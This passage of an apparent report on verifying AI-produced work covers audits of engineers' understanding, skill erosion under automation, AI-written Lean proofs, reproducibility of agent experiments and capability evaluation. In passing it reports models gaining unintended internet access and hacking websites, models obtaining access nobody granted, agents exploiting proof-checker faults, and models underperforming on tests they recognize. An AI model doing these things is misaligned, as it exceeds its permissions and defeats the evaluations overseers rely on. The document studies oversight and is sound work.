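In the other audit, an engineer had seen a benchmark score swing by six points, run the test again and reported only the second result. The engineer can describe three possible causes of the swing but cannot justify leaving out the first run. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the audit tests for lost understanding and not for poor scientific judgment. This gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it makes a pass weak evidence of good research. The distinction is also hard to draw, since another auditor might decide that an engineer who cannot defend an analysis does not understand it.

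A team passes the audit if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. It gets a conditional pass if its understanding has a gap in a less important part, or if the person who knew about that part has left and a successor is still learning. A manager then has to close the gap by a deadline. The team fails if there is a serious gap in an important part, and an executive becomes responsible for fixing it. The developer may not release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors have confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

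The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight group. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could prepare for a second one. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal unless the team fixes the problem first.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. One contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, *n* contributions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

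1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find a failure with probability *d*, the auditors need

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.99, the right-hand side is 16.01, so they need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
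| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

One failed audit shows that the company has let through work its people could not explain, but not how common such work is. If one of 17 audits fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 29%, so the failure could be an isolated lapse or part of a general problem. Bodkin and colleagues treat a first failure as a reason for closer scrutiny. A failure also does not show that the work is faulty, since code can run correctly without anyone understanding it.

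Seventeen passes are not conclusive either, because if 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits find none of them 42% of the time. The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they miss half, they need 35 audits instead of 17 to reach 99% in the last row. Like random code review, random audits can reveal a general problem but miss most of the work that nobody can explain, so the company still has to search for it.

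### How supervising automation weakens the supervisor

In her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens and they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe how users approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop paying attention, and how people tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong (automation bias). If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

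Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

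The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill that supervisors of AI-written code particularly need. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing those errors probably taught them how the library works. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the seven may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

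The experiment lasted about an hour and concerned a new skill, so it cannot show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Other experiments have had different results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the results of such experiments vary with how people and AI interact, and that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. A company therefore can't assume either that its engineers have lost their understanding or that they have kept it.

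Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted code while differing widely in skill, so the finished code can't establish whether they understand it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces and checked which of them reached two international competitions that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. Yao did not assign users to different ways of using AI, so other differences between them may have contributed, but the findings support testing people without AI.

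The prospect of an audit might itself help. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to have a similar effect on researchers. This effect could matter more than the audits themselves, since most contributions will never be audited. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

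### How much understanding is enough

European law already requires people who oversee AI to have some understanding of it. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output and override them. But as Bodkin and colleagues note, Article 14 is vague about how much these people have to understand. Someone who has read the manual and someone who can predict when the system will fail might both qualify. Article 14 also concerns systems in use, so it would not cover a researcher who approves a new training method.

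*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers a more definite standard, the cognitive integrity threshold. This is the minimum understanding a person needs to check an output beyond whether it sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and call for help. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another. A software engineer does not need to remember a language's exact syntax, but must be able to explain what the program assumes and how it can fail. A company could test this by inserting a bug and asking the engineer to find it without AI.

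Falling below the threshold differs from automation bias, which describes how someone behaves when making a decision. An engineer may distrust every suggestion and still be unable to work out what went wrong. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, because AI hides the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of where the threshold lies or how sharp it is. When someone falls below it, Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning the tools, narrowing the person's role or giving responsibility to someone able to exercise it. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend bringing in outside examiners and pausing the work.

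### Objections and replies

The meetings would take fairly little staff time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take about 150 hours of the developer's staff time, not counting onboarding and system access. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate with 99% probability would occupy about eight auditors for three months. A pause could be far more disruptive, since one failed contribution may hold up a model that hundreds of people have worked on.

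That cost also gives everyone a reason to want the team to pass. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access may hesitate to fail a team, and there are few other frontier developers to work for. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company does not choose its auditor. Teams might also cheat. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Those participants worked online, whereas an auditor can watch a team answer unexpected follow-up questions. A team that had crammed for two days would be harder to detect, although the auditors could compare its answers with records made during the work.

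Audits could also lead companies to blame engineers for failing to understand more code than anyone could read. Bodkin and colleagues want to bar disciplinary action and poor performance reviews for people who fail, and to hold the team responsible as a group. These rules would probably prevent open punishment, but colleagues will remember who took part in an audit that stopped a release. Lin and colleagues go further, arguing that if a job makes understanding impossible, responsibility should move to those who designed the job.

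A company that pauses voluntarily may fall behind competitors that do not, and this may tempt it to weaken its audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would make audits easier to introduce. Neither has committed to testing what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest remedy is outside mandates that bind all competitors.

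A deeper objection is that AI may become better at checking the work than any person who understands it. People already depend on AI for some investigations. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR examined the July incident at OpenAI. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). METR's investigators could not have read them all, so METR spent roughly $400,000 on having AI analyze them, but the investigators doubted whether they could trust its analysis.

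*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao in which AI produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. Tao's critics replied that a dying patient would gladly take it. They have a point, because the trial measures the outcome the patient cares about. Chip engineers accept layouts they cannot read for a similar reason. A developer with a check this strong loses less by not understanding the work. But a change to a model's training usually comes only with benchmark scores, which cover the cases somebody thought to test. A person who understands the change is more likely to think of cases the benchmarks miss.

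## Research done by AI: checked proofs and unchecked experiments

Mathematics offers the strongest check on research done by AI. A proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 2026, AI agents used this method to produce proofs tens of millions of lines long, far more than anyone could read. Most AI research consists of experiments, though, and no program can check in the same way whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

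### How a small checker replaces reading

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. Translating a proof into a language that a proof assistant can check used to be very slow. People spent about 20 work-years translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. AI can now do this work, and mathematicians call the automated translation autoformalization.

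One small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every proof in the same way, whether it came from an expert, a lucky guess or an AI model. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives an example in his presentation *Lean*. A number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1, so to prove that 3 is odd, someone has to supply a suitable *k*. If they supply *k* = 1, the kernel calculates that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3 and accepts the proof. It rejects *k* = 2 because the result is 5.

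The kernel applies the same rules to every step, so a longer proof takes more computing time, but the kernel is no more likely to miss a mistake in it. Human readers are more likely to miss a mistake in a longer proof. If each page of a published proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error that referees overlooked, a 129-page proof, the length of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one. A 15,000-page proof would contain about 15 on average.

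Referees do find errors, but slowly. Wiles presented an earlier version of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. According to Anthropic, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, which Wiles then spent a year trying to fix.

The kernel itself can have faults. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a fault that could let a malicious program make the kernel accept a false theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that exploited Lean's compiler instead. A user could detect this exploit by listing the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Careful users therefore inspect that list and run a second checker that other people wrote. These precautions are more important with agents, because an agent that tries thousands of ways to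 satisfy a checker may find a fault by accident.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel verifies that a proof of the formal statement is valid. People still have to decide whether that statement expresses what they meant, just as engineers using equivalence checking still have to decide whether they described the right circuit.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize the theorem, shows how easily someone can get it wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. With different letters, his formal version is:

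∀ *x* *y* *z* *n* : ℕ, *n* ≥ 3 → *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ ≠ *z*ⁿ

In words, for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ does not equal *z*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. To fix it, the author has to add that *x*, *y* and *z* are greater than 0.

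Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon find this mistake. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous. Suppose the author adds the missing condition but accidentally also requires *x* and *y* to be equal. The theorem would then be only that 2*x*ⁿ never equals *z*ⁿ, which a student could prove from the fact that the *n*th root of 2 is irrational. The kernel would accept the proof, and the file could still be named "Fermat's Last Theorem".

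Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than its developer claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. The Lean code is valuable where it does cover the main result. Three papers in the release that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

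Checking a statement can take much longer than reading one line, because every term in it has a definition that may depend on further definitions. People have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, but advanced subjects often need others that it lacks. Buzzard's post mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, even without a proof.

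### Three formal proofs from 2026

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the easiest of the year's large proofs to check because the theorem's statement is short. In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally gave high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

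In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had designed. It maps which statements depend on which others. An agent could prove one statement by assuming the statements it depended on and leaving those for other agents to prove. The final proof used 29,511 theorems.

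Before trying to prove a statement, agents usually had other agents check that it was true. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a smaller result on the way to a larger one) because it had reasoned about a case instead of calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. A false lemma can waste days of work, but it cannot make the final theorem false, because the kernel would reject any attempted proof of the lemma.

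The platform's "Proved" mark was not a complete check, because Prove2Me compiled each proof separately and could in principle have accepted both a proof of A that relied on B and a proof of B that relied on A. The team therefore recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole proof as a single project. One outside tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's kernel, also accepted the proof. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Outsiders would need similar equipment to repeat a check on this scale.

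Readers need to understand only the one-line statement and a few basic definitions from Mathlib. Mistakes in the agents' own definitions could not weaken the result. Many of those definitions are narrow because the agents proved famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, and the documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems. The proof is also hard to learn from or maintain. Anthropic published it without comments, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file. An update to Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thought the project taught people nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

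The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. Finite groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are their basic building blocks. The classification lists every finite simple group: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

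In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that they had to resolve, besides many small slips. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which they report taking a different route. Specialists had relied on the published articles for decades, so formalizing the proof exposed mistakes that expert readers had missed.

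To confirm that Axiom proved the right theorem, someone has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. An engineer who reads 300 lines of code an hour would need 19 hours to read them, and about 72 years of full-time work to read the whole proof. But definitions of sporadic groups take far longer to read than ordinary code, and few people are qualified to judge them. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

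He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is correct. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and the agents could not have proved it. This reasoning does not rule out a definition that covers too much. In the extreme case, the theorem would be true but worthless if the list had an entry for "any finite simple group".

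OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, included a statement that was slightly too weak. OpenAI gave its proof that the quantum version of the theory exists to a committee of five outside experts. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee explains that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

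In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. By November 25, the committee had finished with OpenAI's first submission and still had others to assess.

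Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A kernel cannot detect this, because a proof is just as valid without its citations. But readers use citations to judge how much of a result is new and to find people who understand the ideas behind it.

The committee had withheld OpenAI's material while it checked correctness and credit, which caused much controversy. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful because readers then receive a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But it decided that physicists should settle such a policy in open discussion, and it released the remaining material marked as unassessed.

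### What makes experiments harder to check

An AI agent might train a model in a new way, measure an improvement and conclude that the new method works better. That conclusion can be wrong even if every number in the agent's report is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this happens: the agent compares its method with a weak alternative, nobody can reproduce the run, or the agent picks its result from many attempts after seeing how they turned out.

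Researchers who examined 24 AI research systems in detail use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what research agents can produce and what others can check. Of the 24 systems, 83% had published code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (records of what the system did) needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that their findings were new.

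Nine of the 24 systems could run a closed research loop, but seven of those only reran experiments mechanically. For the eighth, only the developers vouched for the result. The ninth had external validation, but it predates agents based on language models. The sample is small and covers only public systems, so these proportions are rough and may not apply to research inside AI companies. Ding and colleagues found that the people classifying the systems agreed less about autonomy and novelty than about whether developers had released code.

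Traces matter so much because they show how many attempts an agent made. A proof is no weaker if the agent failed many times before finding it, but each failed attempt at an experiment makes a later success less convincing.

Suppose agents try 100 changes to the way a company trains its translation model, and none of them has any real effect. Accuracy still varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best of the 100 changes will then appear to raise accuracy by about 0.75 points on average. If the company accepts any result that chance would produce only one time in twenty, the probability that at least one useless change passes is

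1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Someone who receives only the code for the winning run can execute it and get the same number without learning about the other 99 runs. Testing the winner again with new seeds and new documents would help, since a useless change passes a second independent test only 5% of the time. But if agents repeat the process every night, some useless changes will pass both tests, so the company also needs a record of everything they tried.

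Even a large, real improvement may apply only to the setting in which researchers measured it. An example is the work of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the Claude agents that scored 97% against two people's 23% on having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. If *w* is the weak supervisor's accuracy, *c* the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *s* its accuracy after training with the weak supervisor's help, the score is

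(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model reaches 80% after training on correct answers. The human result would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6%, and the agents' result to 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours, at a cost of roughly $22 per hour. If the two people each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem, so the comparison is better evidence of what a company can buy than of who is the better researcher.

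Anyone with the test questions and the trained models can recompute this score, but it is harder to judge what it implies about supervising more capable systems. Anthropic could calculate the score only because it had the correct answers. People supervising a model on questions beyond their own ability will not have those answers, so they cannot measure how much of the gap remains.

The agents selected methods by their score, so some of the gain may have depended on the particular models and questions in the test. This could explain why the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic could discover that failure only by running another experiment. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs no further testing on larger exponents because it covers every exponent above 2.

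### Which parts of AI development resemble proof

Some development work has a check almost as strong as a kernel. Ding and colleagues cite AlphaTensor, an AI system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). The system accepted a new method only if it was algebraically valid, so people did not have to trust the model that proposed it. ChemCrow, an agent for chemistry, is at the other extreme. Its developers reported that the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

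Making a program faster is similar to AlphaTensor's task. When Claude speeds up Anthropic's training code, other people can repeat the timing and the correctness tests. The tests are the weaker check because they cover only some inputs, whereas a proof that the old and new code are equivalent would cover all of them.

A component with a clear job can also have a proof that it meets its specification. Suppose an agent writes a program that sorts contracts by length, and the specification requires each contract in the output to be at least as long as the one before it. A program that returns an empty list satisfies this specification, so it also has to require that the output contain exactly the same contracts as the input. A proof of both conditions covers every possible input list, and a person has to read only the two sentences that state them.

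This approach suits the small programs on which other checks depend, such as the translation company's release script. A proof that no model above the error threshold can pass would have exposed the change to the shared rounding function, because the proof fails once the script rounds 0.4% to zero. The proof would not show that testers had measured the error rate correctly.

Experiments are needed to find out whether a change in training made a model safer. Suppose the translation model follows instructions hidden in 20 of 500 test contracts before the change and in only 5 after it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. But the model may have learned to recognize the wording of the test instructions, in which case differently worded ones would still work. It may also have started leaving out legitimate clauses that sound like instructions. And the improvement may disappear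 in a larger model or after the next round of training.

A proof assistant can't settle these questions, because nobody has a formal statement of "safer" that covers what people mean by it. Proofs about neural networks exist, but only for much narrower properties. Ordinary programs can still check parts of such an experiment, such as whether the training data contained any test contracts, whether the agent recorded every run and whether it calculated the statistics correctly. People then have more time to write hidden instructions that the agents have not seen, to look for legitimate clauses the model now omits, and to repeat the test on the model the company plans to release.

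## Establishing the limits of a new model

Suppose the translation company wants to assure its customers that this morning's candidate will not help anyone break into a computer. That assurance could mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence: the model cannot write working attack software, it can write such software but has no way to run it or send it anywhere, or it has both the ability and the access but will not use them.

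A model's inability to do something is the most useful limit because it applies no matter who uses the model or what they connect it to. To support a claim that the model can't write attack software, the company has to show that people tried hard to make it do so and failed, or that training left out something the model would need. Another round of training can quickly give the model this ability.

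Whether a model lacks the means for an action depends on its surroundings, such as its network connection, passwords, tools and computing time. Engineers can inspect all of these but may not think to. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic noticed only after the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. A model with strong hacking skills may also obtain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did in July.

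Developers test a model's behavior in realistic situations to show that it will not use an ability it has. These tests cover only the situations developers thought of, and users may find ways around a refusal. Bengio and colleagues report that some models now beat PhD-level experts on certain biology and chemistry benchmarks, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards on these abilities. A model might also have hidden aims that ordinary behavioral tests do not reveal.

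### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A model may fail a test because of the conditions it was tested under, so the test can understate its abilities. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers rewrite the instructions, add worked examples, supply tools such as a debugger, and allow more time and attempts. They may use a version of the model without safety training, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. They may also train the model further on similar tasks.

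Suppose a new model can write a working attack on a program in one of every 50 attempts. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a hurried tester would probably record the model as unable to write the attack. With 150 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to about 5%. An attacker who runs the model 500 times is almost certain to succeed, and can easily tell which attempt worked because it gives them access to the program.

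A single success in testing proves that a model has an ability, but a failure rules out only the methods the testers tried. After release, someone may find a better method without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues recommend that before developers release a model whose parameters anyone can download, they retrain it for harm and test what it can do, since attackers could do the same. They also want evaluations that still work if a model recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms.

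The testers' effort therefore has to match that of the most capable person or group the company is worried about. An afternoon of testing may be enough to rule out misuse by a curious customer, but not by a criminal group that can spend three months on it. A company that replaces its model every day cannot spend three months testing each one.

### METR's capability update

METR measures a model's abilities by the length of the tasks it can complete. People with relevant skills do the tasks first, and the time they take is the measure of difficulty. *Understanding AI* describes a task that involves writing custom code for graphics processors to handle trade executions without losing any functions. It takes a programmer about eight hours.

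A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple version, a model with time horizon *h* completes a task that takes a person time *t* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. With *h* = 40 hours and β = 1, the model completes 80% of ten-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore not a ceiling. If a 160-hour task is an attack on a power company, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

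In early 2025, METR measured a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and the abilities that matter for automating AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

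The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

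Other tests have also found weaknesses in everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. These results are good evidence that companies cannot yet give models such work without supervision. They are weaker evidence of a limit on what models can do, because better instructions or next month's model might produce a useful evaluation, and a single useful evaluation could be enough to speed up research.

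### Why measurement is getting harder

To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The model solved nearly all the tasks, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a person would need instead of timing anyone. Timing people on month-long tasks would take months, and several new models would appear in the meantime.

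With so few informative tasks, the method of analysis has a large effect on the result. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon of any one model, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that particular model.

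Extra human time also does not always mean the same amount of extra difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reexamined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

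METR's tasks may also differ from real work. In January, METR (2026) noted that all the tasks in one of its sets were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve collaboration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the benchmark horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours as of September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are rough, because Naam derived the benchmark horizon from another index and critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

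A manager deciding what to delegate should pay more attention to the short internal horizons, which reflect ordinary, messy work. Someone setting a safety limit has to consider the long horizons, because an attacker can choose a tidy task with a clear sign of success, and a model that often fails at office work may still succeed at that task.

In August 2026, Anthropic stated that its task-based tests had saturated, meaning that its models passed nearly all of them. While models still failed the tests, the company could argue that a model unable to do a day-long research task could not run a research program. Once a model passes them all, its limit could be just above the hardest task or far beyond it.

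Different measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Anthropic's August risk report describes an internal system called Model 2. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But on Anthropic's combined benchmark index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of normal progress. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it many general skills.

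Evaluators can try to set a limit on the abilities of a series of future models. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the trend in abilities to estimate the most that six more months of development might produce. One assessment can then cover many releases, provided that progress does not suddenly speed up. But a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 3.2-fold in six months, so the forecast needs a wide margin. METR could not measure a new model every day. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, because of limited capacity, the organization measures some public models late and may skip others.

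### How much a clean test record proves

A developer may accept that a model can make a certain mistake and want to know how often it does. If the mistake occurs with probability *p* in each use, *n* independent uses are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

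For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the translation company's sample of 3,000 documents also came from it. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If customers then use the model a million times a day, it could still fail up to 300 times a day. If the testers had seen one failure, the limit would be about 4.7/*n*, or 470 failures a day.

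To bring the limit down to three failures a day, the company would need a million tests without a failure, as many as the day's real uses. Running them may be practical, since computers can translate many documents at once, but a person or a program has to judge a million translations. If an automated grader misses a fifth of all failures at random, the company needs a quarter more tests. If it misses every failure of one kind, as the number-checking script missed decimal commas, running more tests will not reveal those failures.

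The rule also doesn't protect against someone who looks for failures on purpose. If one sentence in a billion makes the model leave out a clause, ordinary customers will almost never write it, but anyone who discovers it can put it in every contract.

Testing alone cannot establish much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about systems such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show by the rule of three that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

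Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The versions may share mistakes, like AI critics that miss the same harmful actions, and testers would need about as many tests to show that the versions fail independently as to measure the very low failure rate directly.

Evidence about a model's reliability is harder to gather when a new model arrives every day. An aircraft's control program stays the same for years, so its safe flights accumulate as evidence. But retraining may change any part of a translation model, so 10,000 clean translations from yesterday's model don't count towards today's. The company replaces each model before it has gathered much evidence from customers.

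Past models provide evidence about the pipeline. If 300 releases in a row have turned out well, the rule of three puts the chance that the next one is bad below about 1%, which still allows three or four bad releases a year at one release a day. This assumes that the process stays the same, which is doubtful if the pipeline's agents keep revising the training method. It also assumes that the company would have found out about any bad release, but it could miss harms that are slow or hidden.

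### Limiting what a model can learn

Developers can also try to prevent an ability from forming. In sections 8 and 9 of his 2019 report, Drexler describes ways to do this without understanding a network's parameters.

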